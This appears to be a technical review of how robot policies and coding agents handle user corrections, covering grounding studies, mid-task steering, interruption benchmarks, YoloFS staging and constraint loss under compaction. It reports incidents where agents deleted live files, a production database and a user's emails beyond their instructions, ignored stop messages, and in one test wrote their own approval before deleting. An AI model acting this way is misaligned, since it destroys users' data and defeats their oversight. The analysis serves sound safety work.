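| Goal | Only the goal | 97.9% | 11.0% | 97.6% | 13.7% |

OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.8 per cent on the Object suite with Spanish instructions, which looks like a good command of Spanish. On the Goal suite, Spanish instructions brought it 11.2 per cent, about what it would get by ignoring them. So it probably didn't need the sentence in the Object suite. (Chinese and Arabic lowered its Object score to about 75 per cent, so unfamiliar text may also disturb a movement that doesn't depend on it.)

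The English scores on the Goal suite show that these models used language when the training data required it, but what they learned seems tied to the sentences they had seen. Jeong and colleagues' robot arm had similar trouble with reworded English instructions. This matters for spoken corrections, which will seldom match a training sentence word for word.

### Which steps the words affect

Dong and colleagues also measured when the instruction matters during a task. They used gradients, which measure how much the predicted movement would change if an input changed slightly. For each step t they calculated

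r_t = g_lang / (g_vis + ε)

where g_lang is the average gradient for the words, g_vis is the average for the pieces of the image, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A high r_t means that the movement depends heavily on the words at that step.

The words had most of their influence at certain steps, and translated instructions tended to change the model's internal state most at those steps. The researchers also examined 100 failed runs to find where each first went irrecoverably wrong. This happened on the way to the target in 53 runs and at the grasp in another 18. They conclude that the main problem was picking the wrong target in the scene, rather than poor motor control.

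This suggests that "no, the blue one" is most likely to work while the arm is still heading for a target. Once the gripper is around the red cup, the policy may rely mostly on the images, which show the gripper about to lift that cup. Dong and colleagues kept each instruction fixed for the whole run, so they didn't test this. But this effect would help explain why the robots in *DeRail* often drifted back to the old task, and why backing the arm up before starting the corrected task worked so well in *RoboThink*.

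Their own remedy works on the model's internal state during a run:

1. The system stores internal states from successful English training runs and marks the steps where language mattered most.
2. At each new step, it finds the stored states most similar to the current one.
3. If enough of these come from marked steps, it shifts the current state towards their average.

This raised the average success rate across all suites and the nine languages from about 58 to 68 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT and from about 58 to 81 per cent for π0.5. Making the same adjustment at every step worked almost as well (67 and 80.5 per cent), so choosing which steps to adjust added little.

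This approach might not suit corrections. After "not the red one", the scene still looks like the start of many runs in which the robot picked up the red cup, so the system could steer the robot back towards that cup. All the experiments took place in simulation.

### When the movement code loses the verb

Some corrections keep the object and change the action, as in "push it, don't pick it up". A VLA may correctly take "it" to mean the cup and still have trouble with "push". *Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) traces this trouble to the way many VLAs encode movement.

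These VLAs write movements as action tokens, entries from a fixed list, much as a language model writes words. A separate program, the tokenizer, converts movements into tokens and back. Designers typically build it before adding language to the system, and judge it by how closely it can reproduce the original numbers. But a numerically small error can obscure which verb a movement matches. In a push, for example, the gripper stays open for most of the movement, while picking something up is mostly vertical motion. If the tokens blur such details, the policy has no clear way to represent a push differently from a pick-up.

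Li, Jangir and colleagues tested this on 27,271 remote-controlled demonstrations, whose instructions used 17 different verbs. They trained a classifier to guess the verb from the movement and calculated the mutual information:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the verb before seeing the movement, and H(Y | X) is what remains afterwards. The original movements gave 1.26 bits of information about the verb, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The three common kinds of tokenizer all preserved less, and they generally lost more as they compressed the movement further.

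The SALT tokenizer is penalised during training when a vision-language model with frozen weights can't reproduce the instruction from the encoded movement. In a simulated benchmark, policies using SALT completed 71.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 42.7 per cent for the same kind of tokenizer without this penalty and 31.2 per cent for FAST, a widely used alternative.

Those figures measure completed tasks, so they don't show whether a robot would switch from lifting to pushing when told to. The tokenizer is also unlikely to be the whole problem. Pictures from before and after a movement added 0.282 bits of information about the verb beyond what the movement provided, while the movement added only 0.059 bits beyond what the pictures provided. Still, when a robot repeats the wrong action on the right object, it makes sense to check whether its action tokens can distinguish that action from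 the intended one before blaming the user's wording.

### "Not the red one"

A person who says "not the red one" about some cups mentions only the object to avoid. The robot has to find the red cup, list the other objects the person could mean, and choose from those. If the only other cup is blue, the robot can choose it, but a third cup makes the correction ambiguous.

When a correction mentions a red cup that the robot should not handle, a policy that responds mainly to colours and nouns could fail at the start, because "red" matches the cup and may draw the arm towards it. Ordinary demonstrations probably do little to prevent this, since they mostly pair an instruction with the object the robot should handle.

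One solution is to remove the negation before the sentence reaches the policy. A high-level model with camera images of the table might translate "not the red one" into "pick up the blue cup". This won't work for "don't touch the red cup", which applies to the whole path and has no single positive equivalent. A cost map or safety filter works better for that sentence, because the policy doesn't have to process "don't".

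Software agents have an easier version of the problem. Once the harness has identified the file the user means, it can remove exactly that path from the deletion list. The difficulty is determining what each path on the list resolves to.

### Folder links that led to live files

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 working files. The developer had asked for eleven repairs to software that analyses stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the agent had instructions to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone.

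Ten repairs went smoothly. For the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another location, in this case the live files. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that the project's own script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a clean-up script.

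That script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Only the 7,332 files in the old mirror should have been deleted. The other 48,218 were live. The script also destroyed the project's local history in Git, a version-control program, and the developer had no proper backup elsewhere.

"Leave the originals alone" is clear here, and the agent had permission to empty the folder it was emptying. The mistake was in what the folder's name referred to. The table illustrates the difference with invented file names and lists two possible safety checks.

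| Path in the script | Where it leads | Check on the name only | Check on the real location |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mirror\notes.txt` | `mirror\notes.txt` | Delete | Delete |
| `mirror\data\prices.csv` | `live\data\prices.csv` | Delete | Refuse |
| `mirror\data` (the junction) | `live\data` | Delete the folder and its contents | Remove only the link |

Reports disagree about how the script went wrong. The second TechRadar article describes a safeguard that covered the junctions themselves but not the folders nested below them. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech report, describes a Python script with a safeguard against symbolic links, which are a different type of link from junctions. Holmquist (2015) reported that Python's standard function for walking through folders followed junctions even with link-following switched off. His report shows how such a script can fail,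 but not that this one did so in that way.

All the press accounts are based on a single Reddit post, which has since disappeared. The file counts add up, but that only shows the story is consistent. The developer also gave the ban in the original task, not as a later correction. A reminder halfway through to leave the live files alone probably wouldn't have helped unless it prompted the agent to check the links.

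Other users describe similar accidents but give even less evidence. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one person reports that the Codex agent wiped a downloads folder they had moved to another drive. Another says they asked Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project folder, and it started deleting files across the whole C: drive.

### The PocketOS database

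Jer Crane founded PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, he describes what happened on 24 April 2026. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the production database, which customers were using.

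To do this, the agent used an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says he didn't know it could delete volumes. The deletion took a single command, with no request for confirmation.

This case is easier to check because Railway published its own account. Abdelwahab confirms the command and the token's wide access in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The table lists the main claims by source.

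| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted a production volume with one command | Crane and Railway |
| The token gave access to the whole account | Crane and Railway |
| Railway's system carried out the deletion immediately, with no undo | Crane and Railway |
| The agent was working on a routine staging task | Crane |
| The agent assumed that the volume belonged only to staging | The agent's own reply |

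Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane says they couldn't be restricted at all, whereas Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Accounts of the recovery also differ. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, and *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) gives that as the outcome. But Chandler also quotes a Railway spokesperson who says the company restored the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports the recovery too. Crane probably wrote his post before Railway had finished restoring the data.

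The agent exceeded its task regardless of what it believed about the volume, because nobody had asked it to delete anything. The case also involves misgrounding only if the agent's explanation is right. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, which wouldn't have shown whether the volume belonged to staging or production.

### What the agent's explanation is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had broken every principle it had been given. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises readers to be sceptical of details from the chatbot.

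A language model writes such a reply after the event, using the text in its context window. Here that presumably included the command, the model's rules and a question from a user who had just lost a database. The model can reread its earlier words, but it has no separate record of the calculations that produced the command. It might write "I guessed" whether or not the distinction between staging and production played any part in its decision, because a guess is a plausible explanation for an unchecked deletion.

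The rule the agent quoted also fits the event poorly. It bans destructive Git commands unless the user requests them, but the agent deleted the volume through Railway's interface, not with Git. In its reply, the agent stretched the rule to cover the deletion and then admitted breaking it. Crane says his project had safety rules of its own, so the agent may well have broken some, but the rule it quoted is weak evidence of that.

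An explanation is more useful when it points to something a person can check. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation after Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac. Claude pointed to a logged command, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, whose last item is the user's entire home folder. Anyone with the log can confirm that the command included the folder, but not Claude's claim that the agent included it by accident.

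A better way to look for a cause is to rerun the agent many times from the same saved context, in a disposable copy of the system, with one detail changed, such as labelling the volume "production". If the deletions became much rarer, the missing label was probably part of the cause. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab describes such a test.

### Checking the target before acting

Agents often restate what they are about to do, but this helps only if the statement contains new information. If the PocketOS agent had written "I'll delete the staging volume", it would have repeated the assumption it said it had made, whereas "I'll delete the volume attached to the production database" would have exposed that assumption. The agent therefore has to look up the volume's environment with a read-only query first, and then state the result.

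A read-only check might also have saved the files in the folder-link case. The agent could have run its script in a mode that only listed the files to delete. The list would have had 55,550 entries for a mirror with 7,332 ordinary files, and a simple limit in the harness could have caught that discrepancy. It would be better for the harness to request confirmation only for such discrepancies than for every deletion.

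Checking where a path leads takes little effort. Python 3.12 added a function that recognises junctions, in the change *Add isjunction methods for checking if a path is a junction*. A clean-up script can find each file's real location just before deleting it, refuse to delete anything outside the permitted folder, and remove a junction without entering it.

This only works for links on a disk, so it can't reveal, for example, that two websites share a database. Chandler describes a case from March 2026 in which Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, was also using its infrastructure for a new site. Claude Code tried to remove duplicates it had created by mistake and deleted DataTalks.Club's production database. Grigorev then added backups, daily tests that they could be restored, and protection against deletion, but didn't change the agent.

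Such measures limit the damage from an agent's mistakes, though they don't improve its grounding. Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, including any deleted through the interface that the PocketOS agent used. A token restricted to the staging project would have helped even more, because the agent couldn't have used it to delete the production volume. Holding file changes for review gives similar protection on a user's own computer.

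A robot has no exact equivalent of looking up a file path. It can say "taking the blue cup" before it closes the gripper, but if a high-level model produces the sentence and a separate policy moves the arm, the sentence shows only which object the high-level model selected. Marking the arm's predicted destination on the camera image would be a better check.

The more lasting remedy is to train VLAs on the same scene with different instructions, so that the image alone no longer reveals the task. The English results on LIBERO's Goal suite suggest this works for familiar sentences. Dong and colleagues also trained OpenVLA-OFT further with Chinese instructions, which raised its success on that suite from 9.8 to 76.4 per cent. Training on only the half of the steps where language mattered most still gave 72 per cent. Training on a random half gave zero, worse than no extra training, so that run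 may have had some other fault.

Training data for corrections should include scenes where the arm is already moving towards the wrong object. "Not the red one" and "not the blue one" should both appear with the same scene, so that the network can't do well by reacting to a colour alone. A test could use the same pairs, changing only the sentence and counting how often the arm changes its target.

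## Corrections that arrive in the middle of a task

A software agent is hard to correct while it is working because its model takes no new input while generating text or while a command runs. Like a correction given to a robot halfway through an action chunk, one typed during that time has to wait. The model receives it only when the harness next calls the model.

An agent works in turns. A turn begins with a message from the user and ends when the agent hands control back. In between, the model may make dozens of tool calls. When the user types during a turn, the harness can do one of three things:

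- Queue the message until the turn ends.
- Insert it between two tool calls, which developers call steering.
- Cancel the turn and start a new one with the message.

OpenClaw's *Steering queue* gives the exact order for steering in OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and message through chat apps:

1. The model asks for one or more tool calls.
2. The harness runs the whole batch.
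3. The harness collects any messages the user has sent in the meantime.
4. It adds them to the conversation and calls the model again.

This order keeps each tool's result next to the request that produced it. It also means that if the model issues five deletions in one batch, a message that arrives during the first won't stop the other four.

Pressing Enter while an agent is working has different effects in different products. In Claude Code, the message reaches the model as soon as the running tool calls finish, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. Cursor holds the message until the turn ends, according to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor's queued message doesn't work well with Codex models*, but a different key sends it at once. Developers who build on GitHub's Copilot can either send a message into the current turn, which is called steering, or queue it until the turn ends.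 GitHub's *Steering and queueing* recommends steering for corrections, but warns that several steering messages in quick succession can make the agent's work worse. A steering message that arrives too late for the current turn goes to the front of the queue.

### A typed "stop" and a stop command

A "stop" sent as a steering message is ordinary text that waits for the current tool calls to finish, and then the model has to read it and act on it. A stop command, such as pressing Esc in Claude Code, goes to the harness, which interrupts the turn without input from the model.

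OpenClaw's harness also treats some typed messages as stop commands. OpenClaw lists the phrases, which include "please stop", "halt" and "do not do that". A February 2026 release extended the list and made the harness accept "STOP OPENCLAW!!!", as OpenClaw (2026) records. The phrase has to be the whole message, so "stop, don't delete that file" would presumably go to the model as ordinary text. (That month, Willison (2026) quoted a user who couldn't stop OpenClaw from deleting an inbox by phone and had to run to the computer.)

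Sending a message immediately doesn't necessarily stop a running command. In Claude Code, Ctrl+Enter delivers a message without waiting for a running shell command to finish, but the harness moves that command to the background, where it keeps running while the model reads the message. A long deletion would therefore continue until the model stopped it.

### A timeline for "don't delete that file"

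Suppose an agent is running a project's tests and will then delete a file called `notes.txt`. The times here are invented.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The tests start, and the screen shows that the agent will delete `notes.txt` next |
| 2 s | The user notices and starts typing |
| 6 s | The user presses Enter |
| 12 s | The tests finish |
| 15 s | The model has written its next command, which deletes the file |
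| 40 s | The turn ends |

The model could also have put the deletion at the end of the test command, and the file would then have disappeared at 12 seconds. The next table compares the two cases, assuming that the stop key also ends the running command.

| What the user does | When it takes effect | Separate deletion command | Deletion in the test command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types a message that the harness queues | 40 s | File deleted | File deleted |
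| Types a message that the harness inserts between tool calls | 12 s | File kept | File deleted |
| Presses the stop key, then types | 3 s | File kept | File kept |

The queued message took four seconds to type and then waited for 34 seconds. Pressing stop before typing is safer because typing takes time too. The clean-up script in the September folder-link accident deleted about 540 files a second, so it would have deleted more than 2,000 during those four seconds of typing.

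### Changing a request on the web

Even when a correction arrives in time, the agent has to fit it into work it has already begun. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this with InterruptBench, which has 165 tasks on copies of real kinds of website, such as an online shop, a map and a forum. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a flawed first request and a later message that put it right. The message could be one of three types:

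- An addition supplies a missing detail.
- A revision corrects a wrong one.
- A retraction removes a requirement that the user no longer wants.

The flawed request and the later message together always mean the same as the original task, so the original checks still work. Zou and colleagues ran each agent on the flawed request alone, then replayed the first 60 per cent of that run, inserted the message and let the agent continue. The table shows the success rates of six models, with the rates for the runs that never received the message in brackets. The percentages come from the published counts of successful tasks.

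| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

The models clearly used the messages, especially the revisions. The comparison leaves out runs that had the full, correct request from the start, which makes it harder to tell how much the interruption itself hurt performance. Opus failed 45 per cent of the addition tasks, which may be because it adapted poorly to the new information or because the tasks were hard. All six models are older than the ones people use now.

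Retractions helped least, partly because agents often succeeded without them. Every message was supposed to be essential, but Opus completed 30 per cent of the retraction tasks without receiving a retraction. Either the extra requirement made no difference in those tasks, or the agent had ignored it. Across the six models, agents completed 203 retraction tasks without the message but failed 45 of those same tasks when they received it. Some of these failures are probably due to chance.

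### Counting the steps after an interruption

To measure how quickly agents recover, Zou and colleagues calculated

SR(k) = (1/N) · Σ 1[τ_i ≤ k]

where N is the number of tasks and τ_i is the number of actions the agent takes after the interruption before it succeeds at task i. The bracket counts as 1 if that number is at most k and 0 otherwise, so SR(10) is the share of tasks completed within ten actions of the interruption. The success rate rose quickly up to about ten actions and then levelled off. An agent that hasn't recovered by then seldom does.

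The study measured wasted effort by comparing each interrupted run with the run on the flawed request. When the message added to the request, the average number of actions hardly changed, ranging from one fewer for Opus to 0.8 more for Sonnet. The length of the models' output varied much more. Haiku wrote about 1,700 extra tokens per task, or 44 per cent more, and the increase was largest on tasks it failed with or without the message.

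After a retraction, every model took fewer actions on average, and Opus took eight fewer. The comparison run still had the unwanted requirement, so agents in that run may have spent many steps looking for something that didn't exist. The lower counts therefore don't show that the agents adapted efficiently.

The effect of timing is less certain. When the message came 80 per cent of the way through the task instead of 20, success rose from 47 to 57 per cent for Opus and fell from 47 to 42 per cent for Sonnet. Zou and colleagues conclude that smaller models cope worse with late messages. But this conclusion needs checking, because the published results for Haiku match those for DeepSeek on every website at three of the four positions, which looks like a copying error.

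In another test, the first request had several flaws, and the user corrected them in up to three messages. Opus completed 21 per cent of these tasks after one message, 36 per cent after two and 42 per cent after all three.

### Why taking something back can mean undoing work

One published run shows how an agent can read a correction and still give the wrong answer. The user asked whether walking or driving to a university would be quicker, and the agent filled in a starting point and requested the routes. The user then said to start from Randyland, but the agent left the old starting point in the form, so its answer described the old route. In a successful run of the same task, the agent changed the form and requested the routes again before answering.

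A retraction can also leave the effects of an earlier instruction in place. Suppose a user asks for the best-rated headphones under £50 and then says "forget the price limit". If the agent has already applied a price filter, the page will keep hiding headphones over £50 until the agent clears the filter.

Clearing a filter takes one click, but other work is harder to undo. For example, a user might ask an agent to shrink a folder of photos and upload them to a website, and then say "actually, leave them full size". The agent has to stop shrinking photos, restore the ones it has already shrunk and replace the small copies on the website. If it overwrote the originals, it can't restore them. The interruptions in InterruptBench are milder, because Zou and colleagues designed them not to invalidate earlier progress.

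### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Many models reason at length, sometimes for minutes, before they answer or call a tool. If the harness waits for the model to finish, the correction may arrive after the model has solved the wrong problem. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2026, first released in October 2025), Wu, Miroyan and colleagues tested what happens when the correction arrives during the reasoning.

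They used maths and programming problems and mainly three open-weight models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. Each model first solved a problem without interruption. The researchers then cut its reasoning at a chosen point, between 10 and 90 per cent of the way through, inserted a message and let the model continue. They tried three kinds of interruption:

- A hard interruption closes the reasoning, so the model has to answer immediately.
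- A speed-up request asks for a faster answer but lets the reasoning continue.
- An update changes the problem, for example by saying that scores run from 1 to y instead of from 0 to y.

Accuracy was generally lower the earlier a hard interruption came. Models also often failed to stop reasoning. On difficult problems, they continued reasoning inside the answer, which could be ten times its usual length. In programming tasks, some of this reasoning appeared as code comments. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage, and it defeats the purpose of interrupting a model to get a quick answer.

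Asking the model to speed up did little harm on easy problems but lowered accuracy by up to 30 per cent on hard ones. Most of the new errors came from "panic", the researchers' term for when the model stops reasoning almost immediately and gives a wrong answer.

Updates caused the largest losses, up to 60 per cent when they came late. The main pattern was self-doubt. The model noted that the update contradicted the original problem, questioned the update and often carried on with the old version, even though it had been instructed to expect updates from the user.

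Some of this doubt is reasonable, because the researchers inserted the update into the model's own reasoning, where users don't normally write. To address this, they added a sentence in the model's voice saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the problem on the two easier maths datasets and reduced it on competition maths and programming. The model hasn't verified anything, so a harness should add such a sentence only to messages known to come from the user. Adding it to text from a web page would help an attacker.

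With this sentence in place, continuing after an update usually took less reasoning than starting again. For GPT-OSS on programming problems, total reasoning never exceeded 110 per cent of the original amount.

Wu and colleagues couldn't test the leading commercial models properly because the models' interfaces didn't allow interruptions during reasoning. This has begun to change. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) describe a September version that lets users on supported connections correct GPT-6 Astra before it finishes a response. The notes don't cover how well Astra handles these corrections.

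### When the correction comes too late

Once a file is gone, a correction can only work if there is a copy. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40 per cent described damage that was at least partly permanent.

Their answer is YoloFS, a file system that sits between the agent and the disk. (In "YOLO mode", an agent runs without asking for approval.) It works in four steps:

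1. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS changes a copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves the original on the disk. Holding changes back in this way is called staging.
2. After each command, YoloFS records a snapshot of the staged files and shows the agent which ones the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If a change looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot.
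4. At the end, the user reviews the changes and decides whether to apply them to the real files. The agent can't make this decision.

In the timeline above, `notes.txt` would survive even if the correction waited in the queue for the full 34 seconds. However, returning to a snapshot restores every staged file to its earlier state, so it also removes any good work the agent did after the deletion. YoloFS keeps the abandoned version, so the agent could go back to the snapshot, read `notes.txt`, return to the latest version and write the file again.

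Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In one, a program for tidying code also deleted the documentation. With YoloFS, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks, without instructions to look for it. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other.

In the remaining three tasks with YoloFS, the agent saw the changes and considered them normal. One script copied a project's source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The agent took this to be part of publishing the project. The real files were still untouched, but they would stay that way only if the user rejected the changes at the end, and the researchers didn't test whether users would. The projects were tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code. In a large project, one wrong deletion could be hard to spot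 among thousands of changes.

A second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code asked for the user's permission an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and its success rate was similar (99 and 98 per cent respectively). Codex without YoloFS also averaged 0.4 requests per task. These figures count only requests that made the agent wait, so they exclude the final review, which is the main work YoloFS requires of the user.

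### What a snapshot can't reverse

YoloFS protects files on the user's computer, but many of an agent's actions have effects elsewhere. The last column of this table lists measures that could help.

| Action | What a file snapshot restores | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a local file | The file | The snapshot is enough |
| Reading a password and sending it to a stranger | Nothing | Asking before the agent reads the password |
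| Deleting a database at a hosting company | Nothing | A recovery period at the company |
| Sending an email | At most, the local copy | Holding the email before it leaves |

For the second row, YoloFS can block access to a file until the user allows it. Zhong and colleagues suggest that databases, web applications and cloud services could also make changes reversible where possible and ask first when they can't be reversed.

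An email program can make sending reversible for a short time by holding each message. Suppose the agent in the timeline had sent an email at 12 seconds, in the same command as the tests, and the program held it for 20 seconds. A correction inserted between tool calls would reach the model at 12 seconds, in time to cancel the email. A queued correction would reach it at 40 seconds, eight seconds after the email had left.

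## Keeping a correction in force

An agent that obeys "don't delete that file" at ten o'clock may still delete the file at eleven if the correction is no longer available to it. A software agent can store a correction in five places besides the model's weights.

| Place | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The user's message stays in the context window | A new session starts without it, or compaction replaces it |
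| Summary | Compaction carries the correction over in shorter form | The model writing the summary leaves it out or changes its meaning |
| Rule file | The harness loads a file of standing instructions into each session | The rule is out of date, or another rule contradicts it |
| Searchable memory | The harness stores the correction and looks it up when a task seems related | The search doesn't find it |
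| Check in the harness | A program blocks actions that break the rule | The agent gets the same result through an action the check doesn't cover |

A check in the harness works regardless of what the model writes. In the other four places the correction is only text, so the model can read it and still not follow it.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that OpenClaw had started deleting her emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. The post soon had close to 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026). The AI Incident Database (2026) dates the incident to 23 February.

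Willison quotes her explanation. She had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which, she wrote, the agent lost her original instruction.

Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to clear out old messages. One comment describes a "nuclear option" that would throw away everything from before 15 February except emails on a keep list. At 6:00 pm she asked what the agent was doing. She typed "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She then ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and killed its processes.

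Compaction doesn't easily explain why these messages failed, because she sent them after the deletions had begun. They may have been queued behind running commands, or the model may have processed them and kept deleting. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters told her a plain "stop" is a built-in command, but none of her messages consisted of that word alone. OpenClaw's list of stop phrases now covers two of her three messages.

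Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that the agent threw away or archived hundreds of emails. When Yue asked afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply doesn't rule out her explanation that compaction had removed the instruction, because her question had just repeated it.

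*Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* (Windows Central) and Tom's Hardware give compaction as the cause, but both rely on Yue's posts. These reports don't include the summary the agent was working from, which would settle whether compaction was the cause.

### Recreating the deletion

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether compaction could cause such a deletion. The test inbox held 460 emails, mostly from a public archive of messages from the energy company Enron, and came to about 157,000 tokens. The harness compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens, which an agent reading through the inbox would reach after about 290 emails. A small inbox would never trigger compaction.

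The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, and nothing in the harness stopped it from deleting emails. The user asked it to suggest emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". After compaction, the agent continued from the summary and a scripted message such as "Keep going."

The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each with five different messages, which gave 100 runs. No agent deleted anything before compaction. The table shows what happened afterwards.

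| Runs | Number | With an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Summary kept the constraint | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Summary dropped the constraint | 75 | 28 (37%) |
| All runs | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| All runs repeated, with the constraint restated | 100 | 13 (13%) |

The 25 runs that kept the constraint come from only five summaries, so the percentages are less precise than they would be with 100 independent runs. Still, three-quarters of the summaries lost the constraint, even though the prompt, which OpenClaw also uses, has a heading for constraints and preferences.

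In one published run, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. An agent with only this summary could easily take "Keep going" as permission to delete.

Restating the constraint in the first message after compaction more than halved the number of runs with deletions. In one of the remaining failures, the agent wrote the approval itself and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while issuing the delete command, and eventually deleted eight emails.

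The experiment makes Yue's explanation more credible, because the same kind of instruction disappeared under the same summary prompt, but it can't confirm what happened in her inbox.

### What summaries leave out

Wang and colleagues also ran a broader test with 15 constraints, ranging from "wait for my go-ahead" to a preference for metric units. They added each one to the first user message of 50 long conversations in each of three settings, had a model compact each conversation, and checked whether the summary still contained the constraint.

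On average, only 17 per cent of constraints survived. The table shows how much this varied with the model and the prompt. (GPT-5.4-mini had conversations of about 220,000 tokens and the other model 100,000, so the two aren't directly comparable.)

| Model and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
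| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The chat results probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers built each long chat from about 128 separate conversations, so it would be reasonable for a summary of them all to omit a rule from the first. But gpt-oss-120b's research tasks were single continuous runs, and it still lost at least four out of five constraints.

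The methods did little better with real constraints. The researchers found 126 constraints, such as an instruction to ignore certain errors, in bug reports and feature requests that coding agents had worked on. No method kept more than 28.6 per cent of them.

Summaries stay about the same length however long the conversation is, so a longer conversation leaves less room for each constraint. In the tool-use setting, retention reached about 90 per cent for conversations of 10,000 tokens. Retention also depended on where the constraint appeared. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36 per cent of constraints from the start of a conversation, 57 per cent from the middle and 80 per cent from the end. People tend to give instructions like Yue's at the start, where retention was lowest.

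Users can make a correction slightly more likely to persist. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 9 to 22 per cent in one comparison. Repetition also helped, though most of the gain came within the first ten repeats.

### Keeping constraints out of the summary

In the chat setting, telling the summarising model to preserve every constraint raised retention from 1.3 to 24.8 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 per cent for Qwen3.

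Wang and colleagues got much better results by keeping constraints out of the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting constraint to a separate list. The harness attaches this list to the end of every summary, so compaction never changes it. The list contained 90 to 95 per cent of the constraints, depending on the setting.

It was least reliable for limits on actions, such as waiting for approval before sending an email, and caught 83 per cent of those in chats. An agent also does the most damage when it loses these limits.

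The small model also has instructions to skip anything that applies only to the current task and to leave out doubtful cases. It might therefore skip "don't act until I tell you to" when the sentence refers to one inbox. The reported tests of the list didn't include the inbox case.

### Forgotten or disobeyed

An agent has forgotten a correction if the text is no longer in its context window when it acts. If the text is there and the agent violates the correction anyway, it has failed to comply. Restating the correction fixes forgetting, but may do little if the text was already in the context window.

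Wang and colleagues' tests help separate the two. After each conversation, they gave gpt-oss-120b a request with two possible responses, only one of which obeyed the constraint. For example, if the constraint was to wait for approval, the request might be to email a colleague, and the model could either show a draft or send the email. The table shows how often it chose the response that obeyed. The summaries in the table are those gpt-oss-120b wrote with OpenClaw's prompt.

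| What the model received | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation without the constraint | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| Full conversation with the constraint at the start | 65% | 71% | 59% |
| Summary | 61% | 56% | 51% |
| Summary with the constraint added at the end | 98% | 96% | 95% |

In the second row, the model often chose the wrong response even though the constraint was still in the context window, so forgetting can't be the cause. A larger context window would postpone compaction but wouldn't solve this problem. The model followed the constraint reliably only when the constraint came right before the request.

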